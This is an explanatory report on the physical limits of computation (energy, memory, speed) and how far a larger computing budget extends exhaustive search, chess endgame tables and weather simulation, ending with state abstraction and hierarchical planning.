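At the finest level of detail, the laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so the difference between those two cases must persist somewhere outside the memory. It goes into the random motion of molecules around the machine, as heat.

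A machine that replaces a detailed record with a summary and then clears the record must also use some energy. The amount required is tiny, less than 10^-18 joules at room temperature for the panel of 300 switches (author's arithmetic).

A machine running at the speed limit would need a lot of energy to erase bits. One kilogram converted entirely into energy would supply enough for about 3 × 10^37 erasures at room temperature. If the ultimate laptop erased a bit with every operation, it would use up that energy in about 6 × 10^-14 seconds (author's arithmetic).

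In principle, reversible computing avoids the energy use that comes with erasing information, because it never discards any. A NOT gate is already reversible because it swaps 0 and 1, so the input can be worked out from the output. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate computes AND without this loss. It takes three bits, leaves the first two as they are, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

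In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a machine can perform any computation in reversible steps. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards. This returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything, but it requires more memory and about twice as many steps. Bennett also found ways to clear the working memory in stages, which saves space but takes even more steps. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

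Every physical machine makes errors, though, and correcting them brings back some of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits. Error correction fills blank bits with noise, which the machine must either erase or store. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that if each step fails with a small probability ε, correction has to remove about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder per step. The total number of bits to remove therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, however reliable the machine is. With one error in a billion steps, the machine has to erase about one bit every 33 million steps (author's arithmetic).

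The surface of Lloyd's ultimate laptop can radiate noisy bits away only at a limited rate. He found that, at full speed, the laptop must make fewer than one error in 10^10 operations to avoid overheating. Even then it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He took this as a sign that a computer would have to run well below the speed limit.

### Why growth is at best polynomial

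For a machine of a given design, doubling the matter roughly doubles both its memory and its speed. Increasing either therefore requires more matter, and no machine can gather matter faster than light travels. In time t, it can use only the matter within a sphere of radius ct, whose volume grows as t^3. If matter filled space evenly, the energy within reach would also grow as t^3, and the number of operations would grow as t^4 because the machine would also have longer to run.

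Gravity slows this growth further. A sphere of radius R can hold at most about Rc^4/2G of energy, where G is the gravitational constant, before it collapses into a black hole. The maximum energy in a region therefore grows in proportion to its radius, not its volume. Putting this maximum into the Bekenstein bound gives πR²c³/(ħG ln 2) bits, so the maximum information a region can hold grows in proportion to its surface area.

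The same maximum energy limits speed. The Margolus-Levitin bound allows a region of radius ct to perform at most (t/t_P)²/π operations in time t, where t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds (author's arithmetic). Memory and operations thus both grow at most as t^2. Doubling the time quadruples the maximum number of operations, which is enough to go through the states of two more switches.

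Some schemes try to get around this with relativity, since clocks in relative motion can record different amounts of time. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) examines schemes in which a computer runs for ages while little time passes for its user. In flat, empty space, this requires the user to accelerate. Under the paper's formula, a user who accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for 40 years, by the user's own clock, would give the computer about 900 million years to run (author's arithmetic).

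However, an accelerating observer encounters thermal radiation, known as the Unruh effect, whose temperature rises with the acceleration. Borsten and Kim showed that a user who can survive temperatures up to T gains at most a factor of exp(πkTτ/ħ) over a time τ on the user's own clock. This bound is exponential, so premise 2 holds only if one counts time on the computer's clock. But the computer in the example still does only 900 million years' worth of work. By the end, the user's kinetic energy would be about 4 × 10^17 times the energy in the user's mass (author's arithmetic), so the energy required grows exponentially too. A digital system would gain little from such a trip, since it could pause while another machine worked.

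In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, the advantage eventually levels off at a constant, around 10^10 for acceleration at Earth's gravity (author's arithmetic). Classical general relativity also permits spacetimes in which a user could receive the result of an infinitely long computation. Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent this. One reason is that a computer surrounded by thermal radiation for an unlimited time will eventually be hit by a particle energetic enough to destroy it. For schemes that use rotating black holes, their argument relies partly on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity.

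### Totals for the universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), calculated that all the matter from which information could have reached us since the Big Bang could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. Gravity might also store information, which would raise the memory to about 10^120 bits, but this figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2π. *The Observer World* (2026) gives about 10^121 operations and, using the area limit, 10^122 bits. At one operation per state, 10^120 operations are enough to cover every state of 398 switches, compared with 332 for Ashby's limit of 10^100 (author's arithmetic).

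If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the total energy a civilization can ever collect is also finite. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), imagined a civilization that sends machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they reach into radiation and beam it home. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, the horizon, recede too fast for any signal to reach them. Matter more than halfway to the horizon is also useless, because the beam would never get back. The expansion of space also weakens the radiation on its way. The civilization could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, or 1/64 of the energy now within the horizon.

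The same expansion sets a minimum temperature. The horizon emits faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin (author's arithmetic), and keeping a computer colder than its surroundings takes energy. Dividing the available energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased at this temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. A network of computers that processed matter in place and sent back only the results could process about a sixth as many bits.

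This total assumes that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration faded, there would be no permanent horizon and the derivation would fail. The total also counts Landauer's minimum energy for every bit, so it does not strictly cover a perfect reversible computer. Such a machine, though, would have to avoid errors forever in surroundings that never reach absolute zero.

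Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, which is possible only because machines still use so little of the available matter and energy. Krauss and Starkman calculated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could not continue for more than 600 years. In that time, 400 doublings at 18 months each would multiply computing power by about 10^120 (author's arithmetic). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. At these recent rates, computing power would grow by the same factor in about 210 years (author's arithmetic).

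Life on Earth has used far less computation than these totals allow. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, counted each chemical bond that an organism forms or breaks as one operation. They used the energy that life captures from sunlight to estimate 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second at present and 10^50 to 10^52 over the history of life. Even the highest of these estimates is about 10^41 times smaller than the total for Bremermann's Earth-sized computer. At one operation per combination, it would be enough to try every combination of only 172 genes of the kind in Bremermann's example (author's arithmetic).

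The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an operation. For the human brain, Lloyd and Reilly get about 10^19 operations per second if they count each binding of a signalling molecule, but only a few trillion if they count the information in the nerve signals.

### A part cannot describe the whole

Memory is also limited because a part of the world cannot store a full description of the whole, itself included. This limit does not depend on any constant of nature. Suppose that ten of the panel's 300 switches serve as a machine's memory, and the machine has to record the setting of the entire panel. Its memory has 1,024 possible settings, while the panel has 2^300, which means that many different panel settings must share the same record. Adding memory does not solve the problem as long as anything remains outside it. If 299 switches serve as memory and only one does not, there are still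 two possible panel settings for every record (author's example).

Lloyd points out that an accurate simulation of the universe would need at least as many bits and operations as his totals for the universe itself. A machine inside the universe has only some of those bits and operations, so it could not work out everything that will happen before it happens.

The counting argument applies to descriptions that must work for every possible state. A world with enough regularity might still have a short lossless description. A program can contain a complete description of its own code, and programmers have written many that print their own source. But a machine cannot in general store a copy of its memory's entire contents in that same memory and still have room for anything else.

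Most tasks concern only a small part of the world, and a machine could describe a small enough part in full. But storing a full description of matter takes a comparable amount of matter. At one bit per nucleus, a kilogram of ordinary matter could store only about one bit for each molecule in a litre of water. A system that represents its whole surroundings therefore has to summarize them, though possibly in very fine detail.

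### How far present hardware is from the limits

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor in a 5-nanometre-generation chip uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature (author's arithmetic). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites a 2017 estimate that is ten times lower. The gap is much wider for whole computers, because a single processor operation involves many transistors and moves a lot of data. Reilly and Lloyd roughly estimate that the world's computers together draw about 10^11 watts and perform about 10^21 operations per second. That is 10^-10 joules per operation, about 35 billion times Landauer's minimum (author's arithmetic).

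Living cells come much closer to Landauer's minimum than today's chips do. Breaking a typical strong chemical bond takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or some 56 times the minimum, and breaking many weaker bonds takes about a tenth as much energy (author's arithmetic). This suggests that much of the gap between today's chips and the minimum is due to engineering.

The gap in speed is even larger. All the world's computers together perform about 10^19 times fewer operations per second than Lloyd estimated a single kilogram of ordinary matter could. He explained that real machines are so slow because nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to represent each bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture.

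Any system built in the near future will therefore run into limits of cost, power supply and chip design long before it reaches a fundamental limit. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein limits among the constraints on superintelligence. They also caution that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

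## What a larger budget buys

According to premise 3, exhaustive treatment of states or plans works only for small systems and short plans. How soon it fails depends on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. If the growth is exponential, even an enormous increase in the computing budget extends a search by only a few steps. A larger budget allows much finer detail when the growth is polynomial, as in weather simulation.

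### The logarithmic rule

If each of the b^d sequences in a full search takes one operation, a budget of C operations is enough as long as b^d is no larger than C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the greatest depth the budget allows:

d = log C / log b

Multiplying the budget by k therefore adds log k / log b steps, whatever the original budget. The same rule applies to tables of two-valued variables, where b is 2 and d is the number of variables. If each state took a thousand operations instead of one, Lloyd's 10^120 operations for the whole universe would cover 388 variables instead of 398 (author's arithmetic).

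In chess, with 35 choices per half-move, a million times more computing deepens a full search by about 3.9 half-moves, which is less than two moves by each side (author's arithmetic, log 1,000,000 / log 35).

Genewein and colleagues report that the computation spent on the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If all of it were used to list states, each year's growth would let the list cover two more binary variables. Including better algorithms, Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate tenfold growth a year, which would add 3.3 variables a year (author's arithmetic). Exponential growth in computation thus gives only linear growth in the size of problem that an exhaustive method can finish.

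Lowering b helps much more. With a budget of 10^12 sequences, a full chess search reaches about eight half-moves. A program that searched only six moves in each position would reach 15 with the same budget, though it would have to pick the right six. A full search would need a budget of about 10^24 sequences to reach that depth (author's arithmetic).

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) shows a similar pattern in the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. For Go programs the gain was 246 points. Performance in protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration also rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially, though the protein result rests on only five programs.

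A linear gain can still matter a great deal. A player with a lead of 242 Elo points can expect about 80 per cent of the points in a match, and a player with twice that lead can expect about 94 per cent (author's arithmetic). A system that gains only a little depth from each increase in its budget may therefore still beat every rival with a smaller budget.

Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess strength to computing power. That probably understates the role of algorithms, which improved over the same decades. They cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him a few years later, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

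Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in computing will bring linear or exponential growth in the abilities of AI systems, or something in between. The logarithmic rule resolves this question only for tasks that require checking every possibility.

### Chess endgames solved position by position

Chess endgame tables show how far exhaustive methods can get in practice. Each table lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result of perfect play from it. A program builds the table backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the unmarked ones are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the tables for those positions have to be built first.

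The method needs no judgement about safe kings or strong pawns, but it needs a lot of storage. According to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, there are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. The eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, so a hundred times more storage is enough for roughly one more piece (author's arithmetic).

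The seven-piece tables are complete. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* credits the first free set to Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. Lichess also offers a partial eight-piece set that Marc Bourzutschky generated. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Only a capture can break up such a pair or let either pawn promote, so the program can solve these positions without first solving all the other eight-piece ones. They make up only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. The set fills 63 tebibytes, and its makers sent it across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

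Even strong players misjudge some of these positions. The tables confirm that Kasparov had only one drawing move at a critical point of a 1984 game against Anatoly Karpov. Analysts had needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly.

*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, which de Man posted as syzygy in late May 2026, presents a program that can in principle produce the complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. He had finished two of the 2,520 tables, one of which, with four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours 40 minutes. Tables without interchangeable pieces can be 48 times larger, and he estimated about 12 days for the largest without pawns and a month for the largest with one pawn. Another programmer, Urban Koistinen, planned to attempt the whole set that summer and allowed five hours per table, which de Man considered far too optimistic.

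De Man estimated that the complete set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect it before the end of 2030. By then he considered the computing time manageable, and the main problem was finding someone to host the files.

At that size, the tables would take less than half a bit per position (author's arithmetic). This is possible because they use lossless compression and store positions that differ only by a swap of identical pieces as one. With six white knights, merging these positions is enough to reduce the table 720-fold. The merging loses no information about a position's value, since the knights are interchangeable.

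A table for all of chess would need about 4.8 × 10^44 entries. Storing one bit per entry, with one atomic nucleus per bit, would take about 5 × 10^19 kilograms of matter, less than a thousandth of the mass of the Moon (author's arithmetic). Such a table is physically possible, although nobody has yet stored a chess table of even two petabytes. A machine that played from the full table would be unbeatable, but researchers who examined the table would find only a list of results, with no concepts to learn from.

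### How finer grids pay off in weather simulation

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each. Halving the horizontal spacing between grid points quadruples the number of columns of cells. The time step usually has to halve too, because otherwise the air or a wave could cross too many cells in one step. The model therefore needs eight times as much computation, the figure Thompson and colleagues use.

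Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2007) calculate that also halving the vertical spacing raises the factor to 16 for processing and eight for memory. They add that the increase is smaller in practice because vertical spacing is already fine. RealClimate (2022), a blog by climate scientists, gives a factor of about ten.

With grid spacing s, the cost thus grows roughly as 1/s^3 to 1/s^4, which is polynomial in the number of cells along each axis. Here a million times more computing has a much larger effect than in a search:

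| Task | How the cost grows | What a million times more computing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the states of n switches | 2^n | about 20 switches |
| Full chess search to depth d | 35^d | 3.9 half-moves |
| Endgame tables | about 90-fold per piece | about 3 pieces |
| Weather forecast with grid spacing s | 1/s^3 to 1/s^4 | a grid 32 to 100 times finer |

The last column is the author's arithmetic.

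The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has steadily refined its grid. Its first operational forecast, on 1 August 1979, used a spacing of 210 kilometres and 15 vertical levels, according to Lopez and Rodwell's *Forty years of medium-range forecasting*. By 2016 the spacing was 9 kilometres. ECMWF says in a history of its modelling that the spacing halved about every eight years. It now produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each with 9-kilometre spacing and 137 levels. Together, the forecasts contain 452 billion numbers for each moment, compared with under a million in the early years.

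Research runs use finer grids. ECMWF produces daily global forecasts at 4.4 kilometres and has tried 0.7 kilometres. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the oceans and land as well as the atmosphere.

The centre has used its computing budget for more forecasts as well as finer grids. It runs 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and the spread among them shows how far to trust the result. With the same amount of computation, it could run a single forecast at about 2.4 to 3.4 kilometres (author's arithmetic).

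RealClimate estimates that climate models need about 10,000 times more computation than weather models because of longer runs, extra processes and other demands. Each halving of the grid spacing takes ten times more computation, so a factor of 10,000 equals four halvings, and one would expect climate models to have a spacing 16 times coarser, or about 144 kilometres. Reaching one kilometre would take at least a million times more computation. A millionfold increase would take sixty years at the tenfold growth per decade that RealClimate assumes (author's arithmetic).

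ECMWF's *The current forecasting equations are still valid near km-scale resolution* reports that the smallest feature ECMWF's model fully resolves is about six times the grid spacing. Even on the 9-kilometre grid, that is about 54 kilometres across (author's arithmetic). Most single thunderstorms are smaller than that, so the model uses formulas for the average effect of rising air and clouds within its cells.

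The upgrade that went live on 12 May 2026 improved those formulas. ECMWF (2026) expects it to give a more realistic picture of how heavy rain moves inland from the sea. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) does not list a finer grid among the main changes to the forecast model. One stage in preparing the starting conditions moved to a coarser grid. Together with a switch to less precise arithmetic, this cut computing needs by about 40 per cent while keeping the quality of the error estimates. A forecaster with a large budget may therefore gain more from a better summary than from more detail.

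A grid as fine as the distance between air molecules, about three nanometres, would take another 41 halvings. The computation required would rise by a factor of 10^37 to 10^50 (author's arithmetic). Because this growth is polynomial, each refinement becomes feasible in turn, but full detail is still extremely far off.

### Forecasts of chaotic systems

More detail does not extend a forecast in proportion. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess. If the initial error is δ and it grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after

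T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The constant λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Each additional correct decimal digit in every measurement reduces the initial error tenfold and lengthens the forecast by the same amount, ln 10/λ. If errors double every two days, one more digit adds about 6.6 days (author's arithmetic).

Storing and processing the extra digits takes little memory or computation, since their number grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast. Obtaining them is much harder, because each extra digit requires instruments ten times more accurate. The computer's own precision hardly limits present forecasts. Polichtchouk and colleagues note that ECMWF's new ocean model halves the computing resources it needs by using single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven decimal digits. The measurements that go into the model are far less exact.

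Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1969 that in a flow with many scales of motion, there may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, however much the initial measurements improve, unless they become perfect. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to progressively larger eddies. Observing smaller and smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less and less.

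In a standard description of turbulence, eddies half as large evolve in about 63% of the time. If errors take five days to spread through the largest scale, they take 3.15 days at the next smaller one, then about two, and so on. This endless series adds up to only 13.5 days (author's arithmetic). Lorenz's own estimates of how far ahead forecasts can reach were about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

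The result depends on how the flow's energy is distributed across eddies of different sizes. If small eddies carry little enough energy, they do not evolve faster than large ones, and each halving extends the forecast by the same amount. Lorenz also used a simplified model of turbulence, and nobody has proved the claim for the full equations of fluid motion. If he was right, a larger budget could not produce a forecast of the weather on a particular day next year. Any system would have to describe that day's weather using averages and probabilities.

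Thompson and colleagues found that the average error in American temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a reduction of about a third of a degree. Accuracy therefore improved only logarithmically with computing power, even though the computation needed for finer detail grows only polynomially. Chaos probably explains part of this, but temperature error also cannot fall below zero, so equal improvements could not have continued forever.

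### One human body, atom by atom

The amount of computation that full detail requires is easier to judge for something smaller than the atmosphere. Suppose a machine had to simulate one human body for one second, following every atom under classical physics. The figures below combine this report's rough estimates with the limits from Lloyd and from Reilly and Lloyd in the previous section.

A 70-kilogram body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. Recording the position and velocity of an atom takes six numbers. At 32 bits each, plus a few bits for the chemical element, that is about 200 bits per atom, or 1.4 × 10^30 bits in all. The fastest vibrations between atoms take around ten femtoseconds (10^-14 seconds), so the simulation has to advance in steps of about one femtosecond, or 10^15 steps to simulate one second.

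At each step, the machine calculates the forces on every atom. If each atom has 100 neighbours close enough to matter, and each pair takes 30 arithmetic operations, that makes 3,000 operations per atom. If each operation handles about 32 bits, the total is roughly 10^5 bit operations per atom per step. With 7 × 10^27 atoms and 10^15 steps, the whole second takes 7 × 10^47 bit operations.

These numbers are within the fundamental limits on density and speed. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could store the body in 7 per cent of its memory and perform the operations in about a millisecond. A machine made of ordinary matter, storing one bit per atomic nucleus, would need about 140 tonnes for the memory, 2,000 times the mass of the body. At the speed Lloyd gives for such matter, it would take about eight minutes to simulate the second.

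Energy is a greater obstacle. If the machine ran at room temperature and erased one bit with every bit operation, it would need at least 2 × 10^27 joules by Landauer's limit. That is roughly the Sun's total output over five seconds, or more than three million years of humanity's present energy use. Counting every logic gate inside each arithmetic operation might raise the figure a hundredfold, and running the machine at the temperature of deep space would lower it by about the same factor.

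Reversible computing could in principle avoid nearly all of this:

| How the machine computes | Minimum heat at room temperature | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Erases a bit with every operation | 2 × 10^27 joules | five seconds of the Sun's output |
| Reversibly, but corrects one error in a billion operations | 6 × 10^19 joules | about five weeks of world energy use |
| Reversibly and without errors, erasing only one record of the body at the end | 4 × 10^9 joules | about one megawatt-hour |

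The estimates leave out the extra steps that reversible computing requires, but including them would not change the results much. The minimum energy that physics requires for the same task varies by a factor of about 5 × 10^17, depending on how the machine handles intermediate results and errors. Anyone who bases an argument on this minimum therefore has to specify the kind of machine.

Present hardware is much further from the task. All the world's computers together, running at about 10^21 operations per second, would take about 7 × 10^17 years, which is about 50 million times the age of the universe. At their present 10^-10 joules per operation, they would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 175 years.

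The simulation would also fall short of full detail, even though it followed every atom. Kohn had argued that nobody could record the electrons' exact wavefunction, and classical physics summarizes their effects as approximate forces between atoms.

A larger computing budget would not let a simulation predict what happens to a particular person's atoms. Suppose small errors in the motion of the molecules grow by a factor of e every picosecond (10^-12 seconds), a rough but plausible rate. Predicting one second ahead would then require starting positions and velocities correct to over 400 billion decimal digits. A simulation with 32-bit numbers would diverge from the real atoms within about 20 picoseconds. It could still produce a realistic body, with the right summary quantities, such as temperature, blood pressure and heartbeat.

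The fundamental limits are very loose for tasks of this kind, where the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of atoms and steps. They allow a machine to represent human-sized objects in far more detail than any person could follow. If such a machine used coarse summaries of a body, it would have to be because computing is expensive, measurement is difficult, or the extra detail has little value.

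The looseness of the fundamental limits hardly matters for exhaustive searches. At one operation per state, the world's present computers could try every state of about 94 switches in a year. The universe could have performed about 3 × 10^91 times as many operations since the Big Bang, enough for 398 switches (author's arithmetic). Even if those limits were wrong by a factor of a billion billion, the number of switches would change by only about 60.

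## How summarizing makes planning affordable

Suppose someone wants exactly 150 lights on in the panel of 300 switches. Grouping the panel's states by the number of lights on leaves only 301 groups, which makes it easy to find a plan: turn a light on whenever fewer than 150 are on, and turn one off whenever more than 150 are on. To carry out the plan, the planner flips any suitable switch on the real panel (author's example). Premise 4 relies on this procedure of grouping states, planning over the groups, and acting in the original world.

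### Planning over groups of states

To plan over groups, the planner needs a model of how actions lead from one group to another. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, builds this model by averaging. The reward for an action in a group is a weighted average of the action's rewards in the group's states. The chance that the action leads to another group is likewise a weighted average of the chances from those states.

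With 100 lights on, switch 7 is off in two-thirds of the possible states. In the averaged model, flipping it raises the count with probability 2/3 and lowers it with probability 1/3, even though the outcome on the real panel is certain. The action "turn on a switch that is off" always raises the count, so it helps to redefine the actions along with the states (author's example).

Abel illustrates a harmless grouping with a wide, empty hallway that has its exit at the far end. Moving sideways doesn't change an agent's distance from the exit, so the planner can treat each row of squares across the hallway as one state. A hallway 10 squares wide and 100 long then has 100 states instead of 1,000. The reduction is much larger when many details are irrelevant, because ignoring n two-valued variables divides the number of states by 2^n (author's arithmetic).

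### What a grouping has to preserve

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies groupings of states in Markov decision processes (MDPs) by what the states in each group must have in common. The strictest condition requires that each action bring the same reward and the same chances of moving to each group, whichever state in the group the agent starts from. Looser conditions concern the value of an action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action now and then follows a given policy. The loosest condition requires only that the same action is best in every state of the group. A grouping that meets one condition also meets all the looser ones.

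*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, shows how the conditions differ in a small grid world. A state consists of the agent's X and Y position, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the colour or raise the counter. Raising the colour loses a number of points that depends on the current colour, and raising the counter always loses one point. The table leaves out one of the five kinds of abstraction, which preserves the values of actions under every policy. Walsh and colleagues did not report on the dynamics for this world, so this report's author inferred the variables in the dynamics row.

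| What states in a group share | Variables the planner must keep | Does planning over the groups find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics | X, Y and colour | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | X, Y and colour | Yes |
| The best action and its value | X and Y | Yes |
| The best action only | X | Not always, and not in this world |

The planner can always ignore the counter, because no reward depends on it. The colour affects the value of raising the colour, but raising it is never the best action. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, every square of the grid corresponds to 10,000 detailed states. Ignoring the counter reduces this to 100 states per square, and ignoring the colour as well reduces it to one (author's arithmetic).

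The first two rows differ in other worlds. Suppose two corridors each lead to an exit in two steps. One gives a penalty of 2 points and then 1, and the other gives 1 and then 2. Their entrances have the same action values, so a planner that needs only the total penalty can merge them. But it can then no longer predict the next penalty, so a grouping that preserves the dynamics has to keep the entrances separate (author's example).

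Grouping states only by their best action can mislead a planner, because the states' values may differ widely. Suppose the best action is "go right" in both state A, which is worth 10 points, and state B, which is worth nothing. If the planner merges them with equal weights, the group appears to be worth 5. A planner that can either move to A or collect a certain 6 points will take the 6 and lose 4 (author's example). Abel's thesis lists the value loss of this kind of grouping as zero because he measures the best policy that the groups can express. "Go right in this group" is still part of a perfect policy, but the planner cannot find that policy by planning over the groups.

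All these groupings discard information, but those that preserve at least the best action and its value cause no loss of value. They also differ in how much an observer could learn from them. Someone who found a dynamics-preserving grouping inside an AI model could learn how part of the world works, while a grouping by best action would show only which situations call for the same action.

### What an approximate grouping can cost

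In many environments, no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied groupings of states that are nearly alike. When the states in each group have similar action values, they proved that

value loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that an action's value under the best policy may differ within a group. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ).

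The proof has three parts. Averaging within groups can shift an action's estimated value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate one action by that much and underrate another by the same amount, so the action it chooses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It can make this mistake at every time step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If ε is 0.01, the planner loses at most 2 points. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 10 points, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and ε has to be 0.001 to limit the loss to a fifth of the maximum again. To keep the same guarantee, a planner that weighs rewards ten times further ahead has to make distinctions ten times finer (author's arithmetic). But the bound covers the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

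A planner can meet the condition by rounding each action value up to the next multiple of a fixed step and grouping states whose rounded values match for every action. With γ = 0.9 and a step of 0.01, each action has about 1,000 possible rounded values. With two actions, there are at most about a million groups, however many states the world has. With 20 actions, the limit is about 10^60, so adding actions can bring back the combinatorial explosion (author's arithmetic).

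The larger difficulty is that forming these groups requires the best policy's action values, which are what the planner was trying to compute originally. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for grouping states with similar rewards and transitions, and the planner can check that similarity without solving the problem. In the version in Abel's thesis, the bound grows with the number of groups, so it is of little use when there are many.

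### Intermediate goals

Grouping states reduces the number of situations a planner has to consider. A planner can also shorten its searches by choosing a few intermediate goals and then working out the steps between them. If k goals, counting the final one, divide the plan into k equal stretches, and the planner can search each stretch separately, the number of sequences falls from the b^d of a full search to about

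k × b^(d/k)

For a 12-step plan with 10 options at each step (d = 12, b = 10), the full search visits 10^12 sequences. Splitting the plan into four three-step stretches (k = 4) reduces this to 4 × 10^3, or 4,000. This total excludes the work of finding the intermediate goals, which the planner usually does by first solving a simplified version of the problem.

Montgomery and Durfee's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993) credits Richard Korf (1987) and Craig Knoblock (1991) with showing that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives a set of assumptions sufficient for this result and reports experiments on problems that do not strictly satisfy them.

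The growth is linear because extending the plan adds stretches without lengthening any of them. A budget of 10^12 sequences allows a full search of only 12 steps. With three-step stretches, at 1,000 sequences each, the same budget covers a plan of three billion steps (author's arithmetic). The plan's length now grows in proportion to the budget, rather than with its logarithm as in full search.

For very long plans, finding the intermediate goals becomes a large search itself, so planners use several levels of abstraction. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang analyse a model in which each level replaces every step with a fixed number of more detailed ones. If each step becomes three at the next level, four levels produce a plan of 81 steps, and the planner has to solve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 small problems. With ten choices per step, solving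 each problem means checking about 1,000 sequences, or 40,000 in total, compared with 10^81 for a full search (author's arithmetic).

Montgomery and Durfee point out that several planners can share this work. If enough of them solve the problems on each level in parallel, the time required grows only with the number of levels, which is proportional to the logarithm of the plan's length.

Comparisons with full search exaggerate the benefit of abstraction, because practical planners rarely search everything. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, tested this on a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Abstraction saved an exponential amount of work compared with breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. The saving was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one line of play until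 it has to back up, and it depended on how much backing up the problem required.

Abstraction also cannot make the plan itself any shorter, and the shortest solution for 20 disks has about a million moves (author's arithmetic).

### When the saving disappears

The arithmetic for intermediate goals assumes that the planner can reach each goal without affecting the others. Suppose a traveller plans to take a taxi to the harbour and then a ferry to an island. If the taxi fare would use up the cash needed for the ferry, the traveller has to plan the two stretches together. In the example with ten choices per step, planning two three-step stretches together means considering 10^6 sequences instead of 2,000. If all four stretches interact, the planner must again consider 10^12 sequences (author's arithmetic).

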